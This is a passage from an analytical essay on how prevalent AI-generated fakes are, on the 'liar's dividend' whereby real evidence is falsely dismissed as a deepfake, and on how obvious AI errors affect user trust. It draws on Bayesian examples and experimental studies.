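The figure of 5% may be too low for the places where people see AI fakes. It counts news from sources known for misinformation and leaves out people's own posts, group chats and memes. It also comes mostly from the US and Europe, and from before AI images became common. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the presenter puts strictly defined fake news at 1% to 5% of news consumption. The psychologist Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the Bad News game, suggests that 20% or 30% of what people see in their feeds may be misleading under a broader definition, like the one used in a study of health information. For political images on a platform like Facebook, he cites estimates of up to 25%. But misleading items are not always false, so a reader who rejected all of them would also lose some accurate information.

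Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that false AI content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. Fact-checkers look for suspicious items, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the news people see, or even of all falsehoods, comes from AI.

The table shows how well the cynical reader does as the share of false items rises. The last column gives how many times worse it must be to believe a false item than to reject a true one before the stricter cut-off becomes worthwhile.

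| Share of items that are false | Extra true items rejected, per 1,000 | False items avoided, per 1,000 | Times worse a false belief must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 1.5 | 132 |
| 5% | 190 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 20% | 160 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 140 | 45 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 80 | 90 | 0.9 |

If believing a false item is as bad as doubting a true one, a stricter cut-off helps only when most items are false, and few people get their news from sources that unreliable. But the two mistakes are often not equally bad. If believing a false item is worse, a stricter cut-off can easily be worthwhile once 20% or 30% of items are false. One in five AI answers in the broadcasters' audit had a significant accuracy problem, so a reader might reasonably apply a much stricter standard to those answers than to a newspaper.

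Fraud is the clearest case for suspicion. Someone who believes a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment scheme may lose their savings, while someone who ignores a genuine investment advertisement loses very little. Even if only 1% are fake, the first mistake could well cost more than 132 times as much as the second. The opposite is true of emergency warnings, because ignoring a real evacuation order can be fatal, while obeying a fake one usually wastes an afternoon.

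Acerbi and colleagues doubt that unequal harms change their conclusion. They argue that a piece of reliable information could counter each piece of misinformation, so the benefit of believing the truth equals the harm of believing the falsehood. This argument works fairly well for a public dispute over vaccines, where the false claim and the correction both circulate, but less well for the investment scheme, because the victim may never see a warning about that particular video. They also cite research finding that much misinformation, even about Covid-19 or politics, had minimal effects. That is a good reason not to assume that an average false story does great harm, but it is weak evidence about the harm from a rare fraud or a forged video released the night before an election.

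The real shifts in belief are also much smaller than the cynical reader's. If a warning made people 4 points less likely to accept any item, as in the experiment by Tulin and colleagues, and 5% of items were false, they would reject 38 more true items per 1,000 and avoid 2 false ones. The warning would still do more harm than good, but it wouldn't make people disbelieve everything. The harm could add up if people saw such warnings every week and the effects lasted, but single-session experiments can't show whether this happens.

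The calculation treats every doubt as a rejection, but people can also look up an item they doubt. Tulin and colleagues cite research that links skepticism to checking facts when people want to be accurate. Checking reduces the loss of true information but takes time. If the cynical reader spent one minute checking each of the roughly 198 items they would once have accepted from a news diet with 5% false items, they would need over three hours to avoid 7 or 8 false beliefs. Few people would do this, so it makes more sense to save checking for places with many fakes and for claims where a mistake would have serious consequences.

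Obvious fakes can help people decide where to be careful. Someone who scrolls past 20 pictures and sees that 6 are plainly AI-made knows that at least 30% of that batch is artificial, and probably more, since people miss convincing fakes. It is reasonable to be stricter with the other 14 pictures, but not to be equally strict with photographs in a newspaper that checks its pictures, because the six fakes are evidence about the feed, not the newspaper.

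## Does the existence of fakes help people deny real evidence?

When viewers become more skeptical of pictures, anyone embarrassed by a genuine one can benefit by claiming it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

### The argument

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, write mostly about the harm from fakes that people believe, but they end their list of harms with denials. A guilty person could make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because someone may expose it. Calling the real evidence fake is easier. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

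1. People learn that video and audio can be convincing and still be fake.
2. Their doubt falls on genuine recordings as well as on fakes.
3. Someone caught on a genuine recording calls it a deepfake, and some people who would have believed the recording now doubt it.
4. That person escapes some of the blame.

Chesney and Citron conclude that the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. They add that people tend to ignore facts they dislike, and that deepfakes give them an excuse to do so. They also argue that if the public stops trusting what it sees and hears, the people whose opinions are most prominent gain power, which helps authoritarian leaders.

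Teaching people about fakes should make false denials less effective if it improves their discernment, because they can more easily recognize a genuine recording. If it only makes them suspicious, it helps liars deny real evidence. Some of the training experiments described earlier improved discernment, but warnings about deepfakes led people to dismiss real political videos.

People denied real evidence before AI could produce convincing pictures. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that some images of police violence in Catalonia were fake, although experts had confirmed they were real. Deepfakes help people deny real evidence only if they make such denials more believable than before.

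### How much should a denial change a belief?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when a denial should be persuasive. Suppose a damaging clip of a politician appears, and viewers think that a share p of such clips are fake. An innocent politician always denies the clip. A guilty one denies it with probability g and otherwise stays silent or confesses. After a denial, the chance that the clip is real is

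P(real | denial) = (1 − p) × g / [(1 − p) × g + p]

The table uses invented values of p. In the third column guilty politicians deny 60% of the time, and in the last they always do.

| Clips people think are fake | Belief that the clip is real, before any response | After a denial, if the guilty deny 60% of the time | After a denial, if the guilty always deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
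| 20% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 47% | 60% |

When viewers raise their estimate of the share of clips that are fake from 5% to 40%, their belief in a clip falls from 95% to 60% before the politician says anything. The denial then lowers belief by another 13 points, compared with 3 points when viewers think only 5% of clips are fake, so most of the liar's advantage comes before the denial.

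In this example, innocent politicians never stay silent, so viewers would take silence as proof of guilt. That gives guilty politicians every reason to deny too. Once they all do, viewers learn nothing from a denial and can go only by how common they think fakes are. Overuse can make "it's a deepfake" useless as evidence while still leaving liars better off than when fakes were rare.

If 40% of damaging clips really are fake, viewers in the bottom row are right to be unsure, and their doubt also protects innocent people framed by fake clips. If only 5% are fake, these viewers should be 92% sure the clip is real after the denial, not 47%, and the liar benefits from their exaggerated fear of fakes.

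### Five experiments with real scandals

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely denying real scandals. They ran five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

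In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or made one of two false claims written by the researchers. One claim appealed to uncertainty. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary by a network of political scientists, gives the example "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other claim was meant to rally supporters by calling the story an attack by opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

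The table shows how much each claim raised support in the two experiments that used video, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Scandal and claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Transcript, rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, uncertainty | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Video, rallying | no clear gain | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments, support for the politician after a text report rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations with the uncertainty claim and 0.21 with the rallying claim. These are fairly large gains for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The rallying claim raised support even among people from the opposing party, by 0.17 standard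 deviations, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party.

It is less clear that the denials worked by making people doubt the scandal. Three experiments found no clear change in belief. The last experiment asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the words. Among people who saw no response, 44% believed it, compared with 36% and 35% for the two claims. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician might also gain by appearing strong or by sharing voters' dislike of the media. The claims did not lower trust in the media compared with no response, although only 23% to 33% of people trusted it to begin with.

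The 44% figure is also a reason to be cautious about the Bayesian example, because these participants did not treat silence as a confession. Fewer than half of them believed a true report that the politician had left unanswered. The researchers had removed most signs of which news outlet the story came from, so participants could not rely on a newspaper they trusted, as many readers ordinarily would.

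The remaining experiment compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore come from denial itself. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials might work better now that people worry about misinformation, but their data can't test this. The gains were also most reliable for transcripts, which people could fake long before AI. These experiments are strong evidence that false denials can increase support, but only weak evidence that deepfakes are the reason.

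A fact-check may cancel the benefit. In one experiment, the gain in support disappeared among participants who read a statement rejecting the politician's claim straight after reading the claim. However, the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant, so there was little to remove. Fact-checkers also need to know whether a recording is real. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* notes that experts have sometimes failed to reach a firm conclusion and that detection software has proved unreliable.

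### Is video still harder to deny?

The video results predate easy-to-make realistic synthetic video, and they were already less clear in the second round. The rallying claim worked against video in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% to 8%. But the second round recruited people through a different survey company, so the change in results may have had nothing to do with deepfakes. Wording could also explain part of the gap between text and video. The politician denied that the story was true when the evidence was a transcript, but had to allege a deepfake when it was a video, which is a bolder claim.

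A newer experiment gives more reason for concern. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, analysed answers collected in early 2024 from 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants saw a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read a made-up response, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

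People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.4 or 4.1 out of 7, depending on the politician. After an apology, the ratings were about 3.0 for both. The difference of 1.2 points is roughly one standard deviation, far more than the 0.10 between the uncertainty claim and an apology in the American experiment.

The two results are compatible because Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work is also an admission, which could lower ratings by itself. The deepfake claim made people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but in the statistical analysis, that accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference, so most of the difference may come from the apology.

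The ratings of the video itself are more worrying. Even people who saw one of the politicians apologise, and so admit that the video was genuine, gave an average of 4.1 when asked whether it was technically manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided". Perhaps some of them misunderstood the question, or slurred speech looks easy to fake. But if many viewers already doubt a genuine video this much, a politician who lies about it needs to do little to stop them from trusting it.

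Party loyalty can also lead people to doubt real evidence that the politician hasn't denied. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. An average measure of suspicion can hide this myside bias. Giving people information or reminding them to be accurate sometimes helped, but only somewhat.

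No study since November 2022 appears to have tested, with real videos, whether calling a video a deepfake works better than saying nothing. The claim that denial works poorly against video therefore rests on two experiments that partly disagree, and both predate the best video generators.

### Denials outside the laboratory

In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who died when a Tesla crashed while using Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on the system's safety. Reuters reported that Tesla's lawyers objected, writing that Musk couldn't recall the details and, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. They did not show that any of the recordings was fake. The judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions, and wrote that the lawyers' argument would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility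 for it.

Another American court heard a similar argument in the case of Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the Capitol on January 6, 2021. His lawyer suggested that evidence might be AI-generated, according to an encyclopedia article, *Liar's dividend*, but a jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. The tactic may have failed in both cases because courts, unlike people watching a clip on their phones, can demand evidence for a claim of fakery.

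Even in court, claiming that evidence is fake may help someone without persuading the judges. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The claim can have procedural value, for instance if the other side has to spend time and money proving that the file is genuine. News organisations face a similar burden. Chesney and Citron expect that some will hesitate to report real events quickly for fear that the footage is fake. A liar might then benefit before the public sees anything.

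People sometimes doubt real footage that the person in it wants them to believe. According to another version of the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, AI-generated videos spread so widely during the 2026 Iran war that people mistook some real videos for fakes, including one from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In March, The New York Times reported that Netanyahu had posted a "proof of life" video. The doubt harmed Netanyahu, so this was not a case of the liar's dividend. More video is a poor remedy for such doubt, because anyone who thinks the first clip was synthetic can easily think the same of the second.

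French president Emmanuel Macron's remarks in October 2026 are harder to classify. After riots in France on October 17, he criticised Donald Trump and other foreign leaders for exploiting the unrest (ABC News, 2026, *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots*). Speaking in Doha, he also attacked AI-generated images of scenes that had never happened (Boero, 2026, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*). He did not identify the images or explain how anyone had established that they were false, according to Associated Press reporting cited in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026).

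Fakes of the kind Macron complained about did circulate. Summers (2026), in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, found a hidden digital watermark in a picture of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly robbed of their clothes. Lee and Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found other AI-generated material and old footage from unrelated events. But the riots were real, and Reuters documented clashes and fires. There is no evidence that Macron was dismissing genuine footage, so his remarks are not a proven case of the liar's dividend.

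But Macron's statement was vague. If he had named the picture of the couple, people could have checked the claim, and it would have been evidence against that picture alone. A general statement that fakes are circulating raises viewers' estimate of p for every clip of the riots, including the genuine ones, so even a true one can help people who want to deny real violence.

### Alleged and actual deepfakes in Sudan

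*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) offers a rare comparison of how people on the social network X responded to a real deepfake and to a false claim that something was a deepfake. Both cases come from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol posted that an authentic leaked recording of a private political conversation was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments and found that 91% rejected Ardol's claim and 2% accepted it. The most common reason, at 35% of the reasons recorded, was that AI couldn't have produced the recording. One commenter pointed to overlapping voices and a navigation system audible in the background. Others cited Ardol's reputation, and a few joked that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

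In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, shared a recording that supposedly captured Sudan's army chief discussing an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. Among 106 of the most-liked comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. However, only 10% of the reasons for distrust were that the recording was fabricated, while 37% concerned Gould or his motives. Another 16% came from people who seemed to accept the recording and objected only to how Gould had described it. Many commenters correctly distrusted the post for reasons unrelated to whether the audio was real, and the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording from Gould.

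False denials had more success when many people wanted to believe them. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that the paramilitary leader, known as Hemedti, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. Some people said the footage showed a twin or a humanoid robot, and others said it was made with AI. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began, and 47% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed suggests that some people wanted to believe the rumour because they wanted Hemedti punished, and others because they hoped his death would end the war.

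Comments are a poor substitute for a survey because people who comment may be more partisan than those who only read, the most-liked comments favour popular opinions, and Mohamed had to infer beliefs from remarks that were often about something else. The contrast between Ardol and Hemedti is still informative, because deepfakes were rare in Sudan throughout this period. The idea that AI *could* have made a video was enough to support the rumour about Hemedti, but it didn't help Ardol, because his listeners thought they knew AI's limits.

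### Do obvious fakes help the liar?

The example of those listeners suggests that crude AI can help protect real evidence from being dismissed as fake. A person who has heard only clumsy voice clones has good reason to think a natural conversation with background noise is genuine. This protection lasts only until the technology improves, and people who don't notice the improvement will keep using the same argument when it is no longer sound.

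The Bayesian example can show how much the quality of fakes should matter. Suppose that 40% of damaging clips are fake, that 90% of the fakes have a visible flaw, and that no genuine clip does. A clip without a flaw is then about 94% likely to be real, and a denial lowers this to 90%. If just 10% of the fakes have a visible flaw, a clip without one is about 63% likely to be real, and a denial lowers this to 50%. If viewers look for flaws, convincing fakes therefore help a liar much more than obvious ones do.

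Viewers who remember only that "40% of this stuff is fake" would drop to 47% after a denial whether they had seen a headless agent or a perfect forgery, so for them both kinds of fake would make real evidence equally easy to deny. No experiment seems to have shown people crude or convincing fakes and then had a politician deny a genuine clip, so we don't know which kind of viewer is more common.

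Obvious fakes can also do harm when the genuine footage is poor. Suppose one genuine clip in ten has a glitch that looks like an AI flaw, such as a smeared hand in a dark frame. If 40% of clips are fake and 90% of the fakes are visibly flawed, a genuine clip with a glitch looks only 14% likely to be real, even before anyone denies it. If only 5% of clips are fake, it looks 68% likely to be real. Wegmann and colleagues found that an ordinary ghosting filter lowered a film's credibility, which suggests that viewers react to glitches in this way.

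A liar can therefore point to the smeared hand and invite people to apply what crude fakes have taught them. The genuine video from Minneapolis was blurry, as bystanders' recordings of violence often are. In the AI-sharpened version a head was missing, and anyone who wanted to deny the shooting could point to that error. A polished interview is harder to deny this way, so someone filmed using force in the dark stands to gain more from obvious fakes than a politician caught in a television studio, unless a reliable record of the file's origin shows that the footage is real.

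## What does an obvious mistake do to trust in the AI that made it?

Someone who hears a chatbot name a dead pope as the current one has a reason to doubt the chatbot, whatever they then think of the news. That doubt is useful if the chatbot is generally unreliable, but if the mistake isn't typical of its answers, the person loses help they could have used.

### Misses on easy targets

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed its help, and they performed worse overall. The effects were similar in the second experiment, whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

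Easy errors may count for so much because they stand out. *Learning From the Slips of Others* relates them to "automation surprise", which operators feel when a system such as an autopilot does something that doesn't match their idea of how it works. People also often expect automation to be flawless, according to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, so they give its errors too much weight and underestimate how reliable it is. The same paper says an aid may do more harm than good if its reliability is below 70% to 75%, so an aid can make quite a few mistakes and still be worth using.

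### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments showing that people also overreact to a machine's ordinary mistakes. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model, each with the true result. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

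Among people who saw both their own predictions and the model's, the model was more accurate, off by an average of 23 percentile points compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when people predicted air passenger numbers, where their error was nearly twice the model's, and when they chose between the model and another person. Even people who had seen the model outperform the human were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its predictions, although in one experiment that difference could be due to chance.

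In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors barely changed people's confidence in themselves. Some loss of confidence in the model is reasonable for anyone who expected near-perfect predictions. But people were mistaken to abandon the model over errors that were smaller than their own.

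The model's errors were less obvious than a headless agent, because nobody could have recognised that a prediction was 23 points off without seeing the true result. The experiments therefore show that people may give up on a machine once they know it is imperfect, but they don't show whether an absurd error reduces trust more than an ordinary one.

The term "algorithm aversion" also suggests that people dislike algorithms from the start, which *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes as disputed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. That is compatible with algorithm aversion if people expect a lot from an algorithm until they see it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' own data fit this explanation, because participants who hadn't seen the model's predictions were more confident in it than in human forecasters.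 But people sometimes reject good advice without having seen the AI fail. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both cadets at the US military academy West Point and members of the public were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice.

### Judging an AI like a person

An adult who can't add 7 and 5 is unlikely to be good at calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call "human projection". They write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

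perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ, the degree of projection, is between 0 and 1. At 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for the AI.

Suppose someone thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees it fail once.

| What the observer sees | Strong agents fail | Weak agents fail | Chance the agent is strong, after the failure |
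|---|---|---|---|
| A human fails an easy problem | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| A human fails a hard problem | 50% | 88% | 36% |
| An AI fails either, if its errors are unrelated to human difficulty | 10% | 30% | 25% |

An observer who treats this AI like a human trusts it too little after it fails an easy task (14% instead of 25%) and too much after it fails a hard one (36%).

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong, however hard people found them. The researchers asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on such problems and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Those asked about ChatGPT expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right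 but 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Participants next saw ChatGPT or a person get one problem right or wrong, then re-estimated the chance of success on a different, hard problem. As the theory predicts, failing an easy problem lowered the estimate more than failing a hard one. Judging from the researchers' figures, the difference was only about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT, half as much as for a person. Success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. The experiment may understate the harm from easy failures because participants always made predictions about a hard problem. People who reasoned directly from one hard problem to another would have given hard failures extra weight.

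ChatGPT 3.5 is long outdated, and its results on school mathematics don't show how well current systems perform. The experiment is better evidence about how people reason, which remains relevant as long as AI still fails at some things people find easy.

### All or nothing

Someone using full projection assumes that an AI that beats people at one task is more able, and so will beat them at every other task. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that this person will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when dividing the work would be best.

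They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI and saw whether each was solved. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For 58 others, it was a "black box".

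Of the people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who had the black box. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, and 73% of people with the black box did so, compared with 55% of those with Morgan. The percentages for giving the AI every problem represent only about 20 people with Morgan and 9 with the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those with the black box were also less likely to give it every problem, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many hadn't realised which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

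The experiment mainly shows overuse of the AI, but its success rates can also be used to estimate the harm of overreacting to failures on easy problems. On ten problems of each kind, the best division of work between humans and the AI would produce about 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything and 10.1 if humans did. Someone who stopped using the AI after noticing that it failed a third of the easy problems would lose more than three times as many correct answers as someone who used it for everything.

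### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library that humans have checked. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

The researchers chose pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked Dewey the same thing and it had failed both. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as a less reasonable misunderstanding. For example, when two users asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and told the other about brands of baby food. Then 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable ones for 451 of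 these parents and the less reasonable ones for the other 454.

Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the less reasonable errors. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors and 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second used the chatbot. These numbers are small, but they measure behavior rather than self-reports.

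Both groups saw obvious errors. A parent who asks about car seats can see at once that baby food is the wrong subject, and can also see that advice on installing a seat doesn't name a brand. The experiment shows that strange obvious errors damage trust more than understandable ones do.

The study doesn't show whether the parents were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall and judges whether texts are similar differently than a human would, so a strange mismatch is weaker evidence of low quality than it would be from a person. But they compared how people reacted to the errors, not whether strange errors predict more errors later. If a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food is also more likely to misread the next question, some extra distrust is justified. The researchers don't call projection a bias, because people who know little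 about how an AI works may have no better starting point than how a human would perform.

A conference abstract describes experiments that compare obvious and subtle errors more directly. Participants were more reluctant to use a predictive model or a large language model after a blatant mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. They showed a similar reluctance to rely on another person who made the same blatant mistake. If this finding holds, people may be judging incompetence in AI much as they judge it in people, rather than holding machines to a special standard.

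### When easy errors made little difference

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a more recent experiment. In it, 577 American adults each watched an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

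Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so the bids measure reliance better than a question about trust would.

| What participants saw | Average bid |
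|---|---|
| 1 error in 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 errors in 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 errors in 10 | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as expected. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had predicted they would.

Participants also reacted less to the number of errors than one might expect. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance at 50 cents would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants wrote their own instructions in this part, so they may have bid less because they expected to cause some failures themselves, and cautious people bid less in any gamble. Still, the bids suggest that people undervalued the tool when it made few errors and lowered their bids too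 little when it made more.

### Why the results might differ

The true effect of easy errors may be small. In the mathematics experiment, failing an easy problem lowered people's estimate of success by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, which is equivalent to 2.5 cents of a 50-cent reward. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Their result is compatible with anything from a rise of about 1 cent to a fall of 3 or 4 cents, so the two experiments may agree.

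A small effect doesn't explain why the parents reacted more strongly to Dewey, but a difference in what people knew might. Before bidding, participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. Someone who has just read "30% errors" has less need to guess the tool's ability from how silly the errors looked. Dewey's users weren't given an error rate, and few people have one for the chatbot they use at home.

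The errors in the diagram experiment also followed a pattern that people could learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with odd weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are, just as they rely on calculators that only do arithmetic. A person who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones. Their average bid might then hardly change, even though the errors had taught them something useful. By contrast, a parent who sees Dewey answer a question about car seats by offering baby food has little idea which question it will get wrong next.

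Familiarity with AI could also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched material about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Participants who regularly followed such material showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. But this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways.

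Finally, an obvious mistake may change people's opinions of AI without changing how much they will pay to use the tool. Participants who saw easy errors lowered their ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than those who saw hard ones. The evidence is weak because the 0.09-point difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. The questions were about AI in general, so if the effect is real, participants were generalizing from one diagram tool to AI as a whole.

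The most likely of these explanations seem to be a small effect and the summary. Repeating the diagram experiment without the summary, and with errors scattered unpredictably, would show how much each feature matters.

### Serious mistakes and late ones

How much harm a mistake could do also affects trust, separately from how easy the mistake is to see. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and the researchers varied how serious that mistake was and when it happened.

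Trust was lowest when a serious mistake came last, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Clear differences appeared only in the military setting. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This reaction can be sensible, because a serious mistake and a trivial one lower an overall accuracy figure by the same amount.

The importance of the last mistake seems to conflict with the "first failure effect", also described in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, in which the first failure people see shapes how they deal with a system afterwards. But when the mistake came first in this experiment, 13 correct answers followed before anyone rated the AI, whereas when it came last, people rated the AI with the mistake fresh in their minds. Dewey's useless answers also came last, so the experiment may exaggerate how much such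 errors hurt trust when good answers follow.

### What users say they do

Outside experiments, people encounter errors among many useful answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. About two thirds of those who used language models said they had experienced hallucinations. When asked how these errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large loss.

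The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the context instead of losing it in every situation. A quarter of users said they decided whether to check an answer based on how serious the consequences of a mistake might be. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but reported trusting it 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

This is a sensible rule for checking, but it isn't calibrated trust, because an answer doesn't become more accurate when little depends on it. The survey didn't compare people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. Some participants also said they always checked AI output, yet accepted its summaries uncritically.

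The survey unintentionally produced some evidence of a broader reaction. After seeing its example of a hallucination, a few participants who hadn't known about the problem seem to have immediately lost trust in AI. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That may be a reasonable response for someone who had never checked AI's answers, but a single example can't show which of the old answers were wrong.

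### When a blunder is good evidence

Researchers call the uneven abilities of AI a "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues describe systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages but fail to count the letters in a common word. Because of this unevenness, a blunder such as Google's answer about 2027 is good evidence about tasks that could fail for the same reason, but weak evidence about other tasks.

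People often assume that someone who can do hard work can do the simple parts unsupervised. A user who has seen an AI fail at something easy can no longer assume this about the AI, even if its hard work is excellent. For example, someone who asks it to analyse a contract should still check that it copied the dates correctly.

How the user came across the mistake matters just as much. Suppose a good system makes an absurd error once in 1,000 answers and a poor one once in 100. A user who sees such an error in their own first ten answers has strong evidence that the system is the poor one, which is nearly ten times as likely to make an error that early. But if millions of people use each system and share the funniest failures, both systems will almost certainly produce a viral screenshot. Seeing one is then almost no evidence of which system is better, however ridiculous the answer is.

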